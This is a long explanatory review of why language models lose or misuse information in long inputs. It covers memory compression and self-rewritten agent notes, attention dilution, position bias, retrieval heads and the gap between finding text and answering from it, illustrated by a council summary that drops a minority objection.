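Even if a summary omitted something, the omission may not have caused a later mistake. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with a sliding window that dropped the oldest turns. The agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where they could look up again anything they had seen. With room for 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the sliding window did as well as summaries or slightly better. Summaries did better only at the tightest limit, where agents completed 73% of tasks with summaries and 42% with the sliding window.

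The team then restored the apps to their state at 590 points where compaction had occurred. From each point, the agent continued several times with its recent history intact and several times with the summary in its place. With the summary, its first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail, and it later repeated more of what it had already done. The apps were identical in both conditions, and the agent could have looked anything up. Min and colleagues could not fully determine whether the summary had left out information, distorted it, or included it but the agent had used it poorly.

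A summary can also do harm by keeping a wrong conclusion without the facts needed to correct it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) describes a model that adds up the price of seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, but accepts a false claim that the pens come to $27. It arrives at $55 instead of $46. If its memory keeps "the total is $55" and drops the prices, a user who later points out that the pens were wrong cannot get the right total from it. A stronger model does no better, because the prices are gone.

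Models tended to say that they did not know when the memory was empty, but four of the eight tested confidently gave a wrong figure when it was faulty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly declined to answer. When Kwon required them to fill in a field with no option to decline, they entered the wrong value from the faulty memory in 72% to 100% of cases, and never entered it when the memory was empty. The correction worked with a note of the same length that kept the prices and dropped the total, as long as the source was short enough to fit. For the council, this favours notes that list the comment numbers under each ground over notes that give only totals, because the agent can recount a list.

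### Notes that an agent keeps rewriting

Some agents keep a file of lessons from past tasks and revise it after each new one. The model then works from its own summaries for weeks or months, without the original records in its input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a grid of coloured squares. The six families of puzzles differed in which shapes had to be changed, such as the largest shape, shapes of one colour or shapes inside a frame.

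In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times. It saw the correct solution to each puzzle and updated its notes after every one. After 190 updates, the notes held a single strategy, to treat the largest shape as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. On a new puzzle that only required erasing every shape of one colour, the model followed this strategy and failed all ten test grids, whereas it passed all ten without the notes.

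GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 puzzles without notes, but it solved only 10 with the rewritten notes. When it wrote its notes in one go from the whole set, it solved 18. Some of the fall to 10 may be chance, because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it would not solve them all every time. The 20-point drop they found on a larger set of 33 puzzles is a better guide to the size of the effect. Over ten runs of that set, average accuracy was 58.5% without notes and 38.5% after ten passes.

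To find out which part of the process does the damage, the team restricted what the model could do at each update. These are its scores on new puzzles after 400 updates:

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes freely | 43.2 |
| Added notes, but could not change or delete old ones | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted notes, but could not reword them | 64.0 |
| Added notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
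| Kept the original solutions and wrote no notes | 76.6 |

The damage came largely from repeatedly rewording notes and letting old notes shape new ones. Deleting notes helped, so losing old material was not the main problem. Padding the input to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points, so length doesn't explain the damage either.

Only part of this is an access failure. The original solutions were no longer in the input, but the model could solve many of the puzzles without them, and the examples for each new puzzle were still available. It did worse than with no notes because it applied a bad note to a puzzle the note didn't fit.

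### Is this how a minority view disappears?

Condensing six kinds of puzzle into one strategy looks very much like condensing 200 comments into a few common complaints. The coding sessions suggest that the two may share a cause. If a model keeps what serves the main purpose of a summary, it can easily leave out an objection from twelve people, because the overall account of residents' views reads well without it.

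None of these experiments shows that a view disappears because few people hold it. Salle and colleagues sorted constraints by type, and every constraint came from the session's only user, so none competed with a majority view. Zhang and colleagues say that their 19 puzzles spanned six families but not how many belonged to each, so we can't tell whether the surviving strategy came from the most common family. In a second run with 250 puzzles, the notes again ended up covering one family, but a different one. A test of whether rarity matters would have to vary the number of puzzles in each family and check which family the notes still cover at the end.

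Truncation removes comments regardless of how rare their views are. If software kept a random 50 of the council's 200 comments, an average of three of the twelve objections would remain, the same 6% share as before. The chance of losing all twelve would be about 3%. The risk is much higher if the twelve arrived together, perhaps after a meeting at the health centre, because a single cut could remove them all.

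Summaries of public opinion leave out minority views even when all the comments fit in the context window, as the council's do, so an access failure cannot explain those omissions. Access becomes a problem in larger consultations. Greenwich's 3,000 comments do not fit in a 200,000-token window, so the software has to split them into batches, summarise each batch and then summarise the summaries. If twelve people raise the same objection but only one or two of them fall in any batch, every batch summary may leave it out as too rare to mention, and the model that writes the final report would then never receive it.

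## Why do models find some parts of a long input more easily than others?

The council's model had comment 117 in its input but still had to find it when writing the summary. Models do this with attention heads, which find a passage most easily when it shares words with the question and little else in the input resembles it. Text near the start or end of the input is also easier to find, partly because of how the models are designed and partly because of how they are trained.

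### How a head divides its attention

For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to that point, and each comparison gives a score:

s(*i*, *j*) = q(*i*) · k(*j*) ÷ √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function then converts the scores into shares of attention, where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*:

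a(*i*, *j*) = exp(s(*i*, *j*)) ÷ Σ exp(s(*i*, *m*)), over all positions *m* up to and including *i*.

An attention head copies each token's value in proportion to that token's share of attention. Every token adds to the denominator of the softmax that sets these shares, so each extra token takes a little attention away from all the others, an effect researchers call dilution.

Suppose one relevant token scores 10 and N distractor tokens each score 0. Since e^10 is about 22,026 and e^0 is 1, the relevant token's share of attention is about 22,026 ÷ (22,026 + N).

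| Distractor tokens (N) | Share of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

The biggest simplification is that all distractors score the same. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured the scores in the few heads of Llama-3.1-8B that do most to fetch information from the input. The passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 points above filler about green grass and blue sky, but only 2 to 3 points above passages on the same topic as the question. A relevant token that leads 1,000 others by 8.5 points keeps 83% of the attention, but only about 1% if it leads by 2.5. On average, one token of on-topic text drew as much attention as 340 tokens of filler.

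The example also assumes the lead stays at 10 however long the input is, but with more distractors, one is more likely to score unusually high. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes failures where one distractor outscores the evidence from failures where many weak distractors add up. A model also has hundreds of heads or more, and the relevant passage has many tokens, so a small share of attention in one head doesn't necessarily cause a wrong answer.

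### Similar text does more harm than extra text

If scores matter this much, neutral text should reduce a model's accuracy only a little, even in large amounts. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this on five small models with up to 3 billion weights. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% accuracy or better up to 32,000 tokens when the rest of the input was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the rest was similar statements about randomly chosen nouns.

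Nearly all of that loss came from rival statements, which gave a different code for the river itself. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, the models scored 97% to 100% when there was no rival and 25% to 52% when there was at least one. Inputs of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 rivals on average. Nothing in the input marked which code was right, so even a model that found every statement about the river would have had to guess. The experiment is strong evidence that neutral text does little to lower accuracy on this task, but weaker evidence about text that is similar without being contradictory, like the residents' comments.

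Gao and colleagues come closer to that case, using distractors taken from Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question and screened so that none contained the answer. In inputs of 128,000 tokens, accuracy dropped steeply when these passages replaced the first tenth of the neutral filler, and only a little more when they replaced the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, 58% of the total loss came from replacing that first tenth. The softmax formula predicts this pattern. Once a tenth of the distractor text is on topic, it receives about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors, so adding more changes little.

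The same arithmetic limits the benefit of removing distractors from an input. Gao and colleagues gradually removed on-topic distractors from one set of inputs and random passages from another. Until the inputs had shrunk to about 47,000 tokens, both methods improved accuracy equally, which suggests that the gain came from the shorter input. Removing on-topic distractors worked better only when almost none were left. Nearly every comment in the council's file is on topic for nearly every question about the car park, so if an officer deleted half of them, the model would still have to distinguish comment 117 from many similar ones.

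*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows dilution directly in a small model trained to read a set of documents and name the one that answers a search query. As the set grew from 500 documents to 10,000, or about a million tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. In one late layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the total size of the output shrank by only about a third. The later layers therefore still received a substantial signal, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

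With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the model named it for only 19%. The layer lost some of this information when it combined the heads' outputs.

Two changes together raised accuracy at 10,000 documents substantially, to about 20%. The first multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, so that the right document's lead grows with the input. The second passes only the 256 best-scoring documents to the later layers. Scaling scores in this way probably has to be part of training, because Gao and colleagues found that sharpening the scores of a model that had already been trained made it less accurate.

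Dilution explains only part of the collapse. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested a conventional search model, which encodes each document separately and so has no attention to dilute. Its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, because the larger sets were harder. Each query had 24 look-alike documents in the sets of 10,000, but an average of only 0.25 in the sets of 500. The gap between the small model's 0.2% and the search model's roughly 20% is therefore a better estimate of how much accuracy the small model lost to dilution. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, close to the search model's result, so its losses may have come mostly from the look-alikes.

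### Why the start and the end have an advantage

The position of the relevant text matters because of the causal mask, the rule that no token can draw on later text. Every later token can draw on the first token, but only a few can draw on one near the end. Over many layers, information from early tokens therefore reaches the end of the input by more routes than information from later tokens.

A three-token example shows the effect. Suppose each token splits its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token gets a third of its information from each position. After two layers, the shares are 61%, 28% and 11%, because the second token had already taken in some of the first. With more layers, the first token's share approaches 100%.

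Real models differ from this example because each layer adds the attention output to a token's hidden state instead of replacing it. This residual connection preserves much of what the token already held. If every token keeps half and takes the other half from attention, the proportions after two layers are 32% for the first token, 24% for the middle and 44% for the last. The middle token now has the least influence, even though the example doesn't depend on the tokens' content or on training.

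Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, turned this reasoning into a theory of full-sized models. They describe each layer by

R = (1 − λ) · I + λ · A,

where A is a table of how much each token takes from each position, I is a table that leaves every token as it was, and λ is the weight of attention in that layer. Multiplying these tables across all layers gives the influence of each position on the final token. They prove, under stated assumptions, that the causal mask shifts influence towards early text, while stronger residual connections shift it towards recent text. Position encoding, the method by which a model represents the order of tokens, adds to the second effect if it favours recent tokens.

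The team compared these predictions with the measured influence of each token on the predicted next word, in ten pretrained models and 30 combinations of model and text collection. On average, the predicted influence would have to move by 9% of the input's length to match the measured profile, compared with 62% for an earlier theory without residual connections. The match is more impressive because, for half of the models, the team had removed all content from the predicted attention scores.

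More evidence points to the architecture. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, reports a strong U-shape in an untrained 24-layer model. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured the influence of each position in four trained models, mostly within windows of ten words. Scrambling the words barely changed the result. The first words had the greatest advantage in the early layers, while the advantage of the latest words grew with depth.

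However, Herasimchyk and colleagues predict influence on the next word, not accuracy on a task, and their main tests used only 256 tokens. The next word usually depends most on the last few words, so favouring recent text strongly may be harmless or even useful. Their theory also does not model training, although it takes λ from trained models.

### Position encoding and attention sinks

ALiBi, a position encoding method, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. At 0.01 per token, the score for text 1,000 tokens back would fall by 10 points, enough to cancel the relevant token's lead in the dilution example. Most current open models use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that scores reflect the distance between tokens. Some dimensions of the lists rotate quickly and capture small distances, while slower ones help a head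 distinguish distant positions.

In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) set the slow dimensions to zero in the heads that copy text from far back. Zeroing 32 slow dimensions out of 128 reduced recall of a hidden passphrase from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions in the same heads left it at 98%. RoPE can also fail at distances that were rare in training, where a head may be unable to distinguish two far-apart positions.

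Unfamiliar distances may also explain part of Du and colleagues' evidence that length alone harms performance. In one test, they hid the added tokens from attention but still counted them when numbering positions, and accuracy fell. When Liu repeated the method on a retrieval task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. The drop in this task seems to come from the jump in position numbers. That jump may not explain all of Du and colleagues' result, because Liu found that visible blank space harmed a small model's performance on general-knowledge questions.

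A head also has to put its attention somewhere when nothing in the input is relevant, because the shares must add up to 1. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that models learn to put this surplus on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, which are the only ones visible to every later token. In one 4,096-token agent session, a model with standard fine-tuning put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context.

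*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that a sink does more harm as inputs grow. If it takes half of a head's attention, the other tokens split the remaining half, and in a long input each one's share is already small. But sinks are not simply waste, since an experiment on the origin of the U-shape found that removing them can make recall worse. And in the small model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained, giving each layer an extra place to put surplus attention raised accuracy at 10,000 documents only from 0.2% to 2.5%.

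### Can training produce the same curve?

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue that models develop position bias by adapting to the kinds of recall that training rewards. Their paper, *Lost in the Middle*, has the same main title as the 2023 study. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights on 100,000 lists of 64 nouns, using tasks from research on human memory.

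Models trained on free recall had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. Models trained on running span had to give only the last few items, with the number drawn at random from one to seven. They therefore always needed the final item, but they needed the seventh from the end in only one trial out of seven. A third set of models learned both tasks together.

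| Training task | GPT-2 Small and Large | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Nearly perfect; recall tends to start with the first items | Same as GPT-2 |
| Running span | Better on the latest items | Same as GPT-2 |
| Both | U-shaped accuracy across the list | Nearly perfect; recall starts from either end |

Running span produced the advantage at the end, as its design would suggest. Free recall produced the advantage at the start, which is more surprising because that task favours no position. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that the advantage at the start arose because the models process text in one direction, so they trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads items one at a time, recalled the first items best and usually began with them. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, showed no preference. The comparison supports their explanation,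 but the two models differ in many other ways, so it does not isolate the effect of the causal mask.

The team then disrupted the sinks by applying dropout, which switches off parts of a network, to the attention layers where the first token drew the most attention. In free recall, accuracy fell most for the first item but also declined across the rest of the list. Disrupting attention at other positions reduced accuracy only locally. Accuracy on running span did not change significantly. In the models trained on both tasks, GPT-2's accuracy curve lost its U-shape completely, while Llama lost accuracy only near the start.

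The method disables whole layers, so some of the damage may come from losing those layers' other functions. The running-span result shows that the models still functioned, but recalling up to seven recent items is much easier than recalling 64.

A second version used symbols and asked the model to complete a sequence taken from the list, a task closer to ordinary next-token prediction. Training on a mix of sequences spread evenly across the list and sequences from late in the list again produced a U-shape, though it was much smaller in Llama than in GPT-2.

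Dilution of the kind in the table can hardly have caused these curves, because the lists had only 64 items and a token with a lead of 10 over 63 others keeps more than 99% of the attention. The experiments show that a mixture of demands is enough to produce the U-shape, but not that ordinary pretraining contains the right one, because Salvatore and colleagues chose the mixture themselves. The lists also contained no distractors, since free recall required every item. Even at 1 billion weights, Llama's accuracy was almost flat across positions, so it is hard to tell whether the few points of position bias in much larger models have the same source.

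Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight pretrained models to match questions to documents, and controlled whether the answer was in the first, middle or last third of the document. All eight came to favour the position where answers were most common in their training data, even when that was the middle, which the architectural theories would not predict. Spreading the answers evenly reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. BLOOM-560M scored 54% lower at its worst position than at its best when trained only on early answers, and 8% lower after balanced training.

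These models rank documents rather than write text, and the documents had at most about 8,000 characters. Even so, the results suggest that the two accounts are compatible, because the architecture favours the ends before training starts and training can then strengthen, reverse or largely remove that preference. This is consistent with the small spreads that Li and colleagues found in current models. Those models still have a causal mask, so a U-shape in influence need not cause a large loss of accuracy.

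### The heads that find distant text

Only a small fraction of heads copy information from far back in the input. Researchers call them retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, describe the standard way to detect them. The experimenter runs a needle-in-a-haystack test and watches each head while the model writes out the hidden sentence. A head has copied a token if the token that receives most of its attention is in the hidden sentence and is also the one the model writes next. The head's score is

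(tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied) ÷ (all tokens of the hidden sentence),

averaged over many tests. A head that copies six tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.6 on that test. For Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and Okazaki set the threshold for a retrieval head at an average of 0.1.

With a similar method, Bayram found that 4% to 9% of the heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights were retrieval heads. Masking a head prevents it from contributing, which tests whether the model depends on it. Masking 87 retrieval heads reduced recall of the hidden passphrase from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

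Harder tasks show a smaller but still clear difference. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, used RULER-MQ, a test with eight questions on each long text. They selected the 16 heads whose attention best connected questions to answers, and compared them with random sets of 16 from the same layers. These are the scores at 32,000 tokens:

| Model | No heads masked | 16 retrieval heads masked | 16 random heads masked (median) |
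|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |

Llama still scored 54.4 without its top 16 heads, so other heads must contribute. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that about 13 of Llama's 1,024 heads were copying at any one step, but 238 copied at least once. A fixed list therefore misses many of the heads that matter for a particular word.

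Ma and Okazaki also used retrieval heads to improve Llama-3.1-8B, training it to prefer its normal answers to the ones it gave with these heads masked. Its average score on a set of long-input tasks rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. Masking randomly chosen heads instead raised it to 47.0, so most of the modest gain came from targeting retrieval heads.

### Why shared words matter

Retrieval heads work largely by matching words. When a word from the question also appeared in the text, Llama's retrieval heads put 9.0% of that word's attention on the token just after the match, compared with 0.4% for other heads. A question about the river's secret code therefore makes them attend to whatever follows "the secret code of the river".

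This method fails when the evidence shares no words with the question. In one RULER-MQ task, a chain of five statements passes a value from one variable to the next, and the question mentions only the value. Ma and colleagues used the retrieval heads to pick 2,048 tokens from a text of 128,000, and Llama answered from those tokens alone. The heads found the first statement, which contains the value, but never selected all five, and Llama scored 35.8. When the team added the missing statements within the same 2,048-token limit, Llama scored 98.8, so it could follow the chain when it had all five statements.

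With the whole text in its input, Llama scored 60.8. A model that can reread the text may find the first statement and then search for the variable it names, while the selection in this experiment used only the words of the question. The score of 35.8 therefore overstates the problem in ordinary use. But the large gap between 60.8 and 98.8 suggests that many of the model's errors on this task were retrieval failures.

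Retrieval heads evidently also respond to some related meanings, not just to shared words. Ma and colleagues also used NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the hidden sentence are related in meaning but share no words. At 8,000 tokens, Llama answered 34.8% of the questions correctly from text that its retrieval heads selected, and 9.0% from text that a keyword search selected. Still, with the full text, Llama answered only 31.7% correctly at 8,000 tokens and 15.5% at 32,000.

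The officer asked the council's model for "every distinct ground of objection". Comment 117 may say only that the writer's mother can't manage the steps on Station Road, which shares no words with that request. The parking comments may not share any either, but once the model has written "parking" in its summary, that word can lead its heads to dozens of comments that contain it. Nothing in the draft points to the path until the model has found at least one of the twelve objections. The model could plausibly lose a minority view this way, but these experiments tested questions with definite answers, not summaries of opinion. The officer could give the heads words to match by asking separately about disabled access, health services and walking routes, but only if she already suspected that residents had raised them.

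## Can a model find the right text and still answer wrongly?

A model that finds comment 117 may still fail to use it. Du and colleagues tested whether models could recite the text they needed, and then whether they could answer from it. Two small models from 2024 recited long inputs almost perfectly, but their answers became much less accurate. Newer and larger models usually lose less accuracy, and part of their loss may occur because they check their work less when unrelated text precedes the problem.

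### Good recitation, worse answers

Du and colleagues split each test problem into the evidence, which held the information the model needed, and the question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, where models usually find text easily, and the question at the end, with essays by Paul Graham in between. The evidence stayed in one piece, so the model didn't have to gather it from several places.

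In the simplest of the four tasks, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The others were school maths problems, short programming tasks and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To measure retrieval, the team asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and gave credit only for an exact copy.

With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, matching its performance on short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them was 24 points lower. On the variable sums, much of the drop in accuracy occurred within the first 7,000 tokens. Llama's accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96%, while its recitation score fell 8 points. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell 44 points from a baseline of 68%, while its recitation score fell 2 points.

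However, the model recited the evidence and solved the problem in separate runs. Unlike a request for a sum, a request to copy the evidence tells the model to go through it from beginning to end. A perfect copy therefore shows that the model could retrieve the evidence, but not that it did so when solving the problem. This matters most for the sums, where the model has to pick out three values from among 47 competing ones, which is harder than copying the list in order.

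### What hiding the filler shows

Essays might distract a model, so the team next replaced them with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on the sums and Mistral lost 30 on the maths problems. Accuracy also fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when the blank space came first and the evidence stood directly before the question, so the distance between evidence and question didn't explain the whole loss.

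Finally, the team masked the filler so that no token could attend to it. The table shows accuracy without filler (in per cent) and the change with 30,000 masked tokens (in percentage points).

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Change | Mistral-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
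| Programming | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Masking rules out distraction and dilution, because every remaining token attends to the same text as in the short version. Only the position numbers differ. The hidden tokens still take up positions, so the question is 30,000 places further from the evidence, which changes the attention scores under RoPE. The drop must therefore come from how the model handles positions.

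That could mean models handle long distances badly in general, or only that they mishandle a jump with no text in between, as Liu's retrieval experiments suggested. Liu also repeated the masking test on MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points once the gap reached 7,500 tokens, so the effect is not limited to Llama and Mistral. Liu then compared several kinds of filler on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 4,096 tokens.

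| Filler | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5 |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9 |
| Blank space, visible | 36.0 |

Adding neutral text lowered this model's score by less than 2 points, while adding blank space, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, lowered it by 23. Blanks and masks are both strange inputs, so they probably overstate the harm from length alone. Liu's comparison stops at 4,096 tokens, though, and Llama's 24-point drop on MMLU occurred with ordinary essays at 30,000 tokens. That drop may come from length, distraction by the essays, or both.

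The larger models of the time were affected much less. With 30,000 blanks between the evidence and the question, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 got every sum right. GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and 1 to 3 on the other two tasks, while Gemini gained 6 on maths and lost 2 to 4 elsewhere. Distractors alone also seem to have little effect on more recent models, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 improved very little when Arjmandi deleted the distractors.

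### Reciting first, then solving

As a fix, Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the relevant text, then gave it a new prompt containing only the recited text and the question.

On maths problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, this method raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy without filler from 70.6% to 76.2%, so part of the benefit is unrelated to length. With the method, adding the essays lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 35.1 without it.

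GPT-4o gained less because it had lost less accuracy to begin with. On the harder of two question-answering tasks, its score rose by 2 to 4 points at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. On the easier one, the gain disappeared at 128,000 tokens.

The method depends on the model reciting the right text in the first step. If it doesn't recite comment 117, the second prompt won't contain that comment, and a retrieval failure becomes an access failure. Du and colleagues saw this with the small open models, which missed evidence in the question-answering tasks and scored lower than they did without the method.

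Copying can also go wrong when the long input stays in context. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning matched ten-token sequences from the input, using maths problems in inputs of 64,000 tokens. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and six other models, accuracy was lower where the overlap was higher. For two Qwen3.5 models, accuracy fell to zero in the group with the most overlap, mostly because they ran out of tokens before answering. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't write more when it copied more, but its accuracy still declined. This is only a correlation, and a model may well copy more when a problem is hard.

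A short list of the relevant items is a different kind of copying, and it helps with counting. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 similar records through a long text and asked models for the total. In texts of 1,000 tokens, models that answered directly had a median accuracy of 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all record counts and texts of up to 20,000 tokens.

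Attention patterns in the two models that Shan and colleagues examined closely suggest why. Direct answers relied on heads that spread their attention over all the records at once. During reasoning, the heads attended to each record in turn as the model listed it. The twelve objections about the path are in the range where direct counting fails, so the officer should have the model list the comments before it gives a number. Even when the models listed the records, accuracy fell in longer texts with many records.

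### Newer models check their work less

No experiment on 2026 models repeats the recitation test exactly, but *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) comes close to the version with the evidence next to the question. The models received a long passage from Shakespeare's plays followed by a complete problem at the end of the input, so they had very little to find.

The table shows results on 400 olympiad-level maths problems. "Tokens" is the average length of the model's reasoning.

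| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Tokens alone | Tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models lost accuracy, though Gemini's 2.5-point drop amounts to only ten problems and could be due to chance. On a set of hard science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini stayed at 89.6%. For the two models examined more closely on the maths problems, most of the losses were on medium and hard problems.

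The models showed no sign of having misunderstood the task. In the examples that Rodionov and colleagues read, Qwen3-32B's reasoning briefly mentioned the Shakespeare text, called it irrelevant and continued. The model reached its first candidate answer in 12% fewer tokens than usual, but the reasoning after that answer, where a model would normally double-check, was 36% shorter.

To test whether the extra text caused this, the team deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in front. The reasoning ended within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often comes before the model rechecks its work, appeared in 11% of cases with no Shakespeare and 5% with 16,000 tokens. Since the preceding reasoning was identical, the added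 text must have caused the difference.

It's less clear that shorter reasoning caused the wrong answers. When an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation, Gemini's reasoning on the science questions shrank by about three quarters, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. Much of the checking that models skip on easy questions may be unnecessary. Rodionov and colleagues also found that the benefit of forced self-checks depended on whether the irrelevant text was present, so skipped checks are probably not the only cause of the errors. Prompts and additional training helped only a little. Moving the problem to a fresh prompt, as in the recitation method, would remove the extra text.

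Accuracy also fell on simpler deductions in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026). On questions at the lowest level of proof depth, it dropped from 99% to 86% when the median input grew from 133 to about 2,600 tokens. Among the longer inputs, length and the number of deductive steps affected accuracy by similar amounts. The models may have had more trouble finding the relevant facts in the longer inputs, so these results are weaker evidence for a use failure than Rodionov's experiment.

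### Does a probe show that the model found the text?

Unlike recitation, which tests what a model can write out, a probe tests whether information is present inside the model. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, from 2024, is the best-known use of probes on this problem. Each input contained either 100 pairs of random identifiers and a request for the partner of one of them, or 30 documents and a question. At every layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the position of the correct pair or document from the hidden state of the last token, just before the model answers.

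The best layer's probe was almost always correct on the pairs, even when the model answered wrongly, and the best probe on the documents beat the model's answers at every position. The probe had no access to the input and couldn't have searched for the pair, so the model must have matched the identifier and carried information about its position to the end of the input.

But encoding where an answer is isn't the same as encoding the answer, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges. Specifying one of 100 positions takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), while the identifier the model had to produce was 128 bits long. A hidden state could easily contain the position and almost nothing of the identifier, and the model's error would then still be a retrieval failure.

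In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated finding a name from copying it exactly by intervening in Qwen3-8B as it copied a name from a short prompt. They stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but still let the final token attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then produced a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, it often gave the wrong person or no name, and the final token's attention to the name had also dropped. When they restored that attention, the model named the right person in nearly every case. The model evidently needs more than attention to the right text to copy the exact words.

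A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Shan and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the running count of records from the hidden states. It explained 91% of the variation in the count in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma-4-E4B. But pushing the hidden states along the pattern the probe had learned did not reliably raise or lower the model's answer, as it should have if the model relied on that pattern, though the team tested this on only ten prompts per model. Swapping the entire hidden states at the records did change the count, so the states mattered, but the model probably didn't rely on the pattern the probe had learned.

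The 2024 experiment didn't test whether the model used the position that the probe read. But the probes needed more layers to find a target in the middle of the input, and the later the layer where the probes worked best, the less often the model answered correctly. Perhaps the model sometimes locates the text too late for the remaining layers to retrieve its content, but a correlation can't establish that.

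### Probes that predict whether an answer is right

Many studies train probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, and some take a high score as evidence that the model contains information its answers leave out. Several papers from 2026 dispute that inference by comparing the probe with predictors that don't use the model's internal states. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

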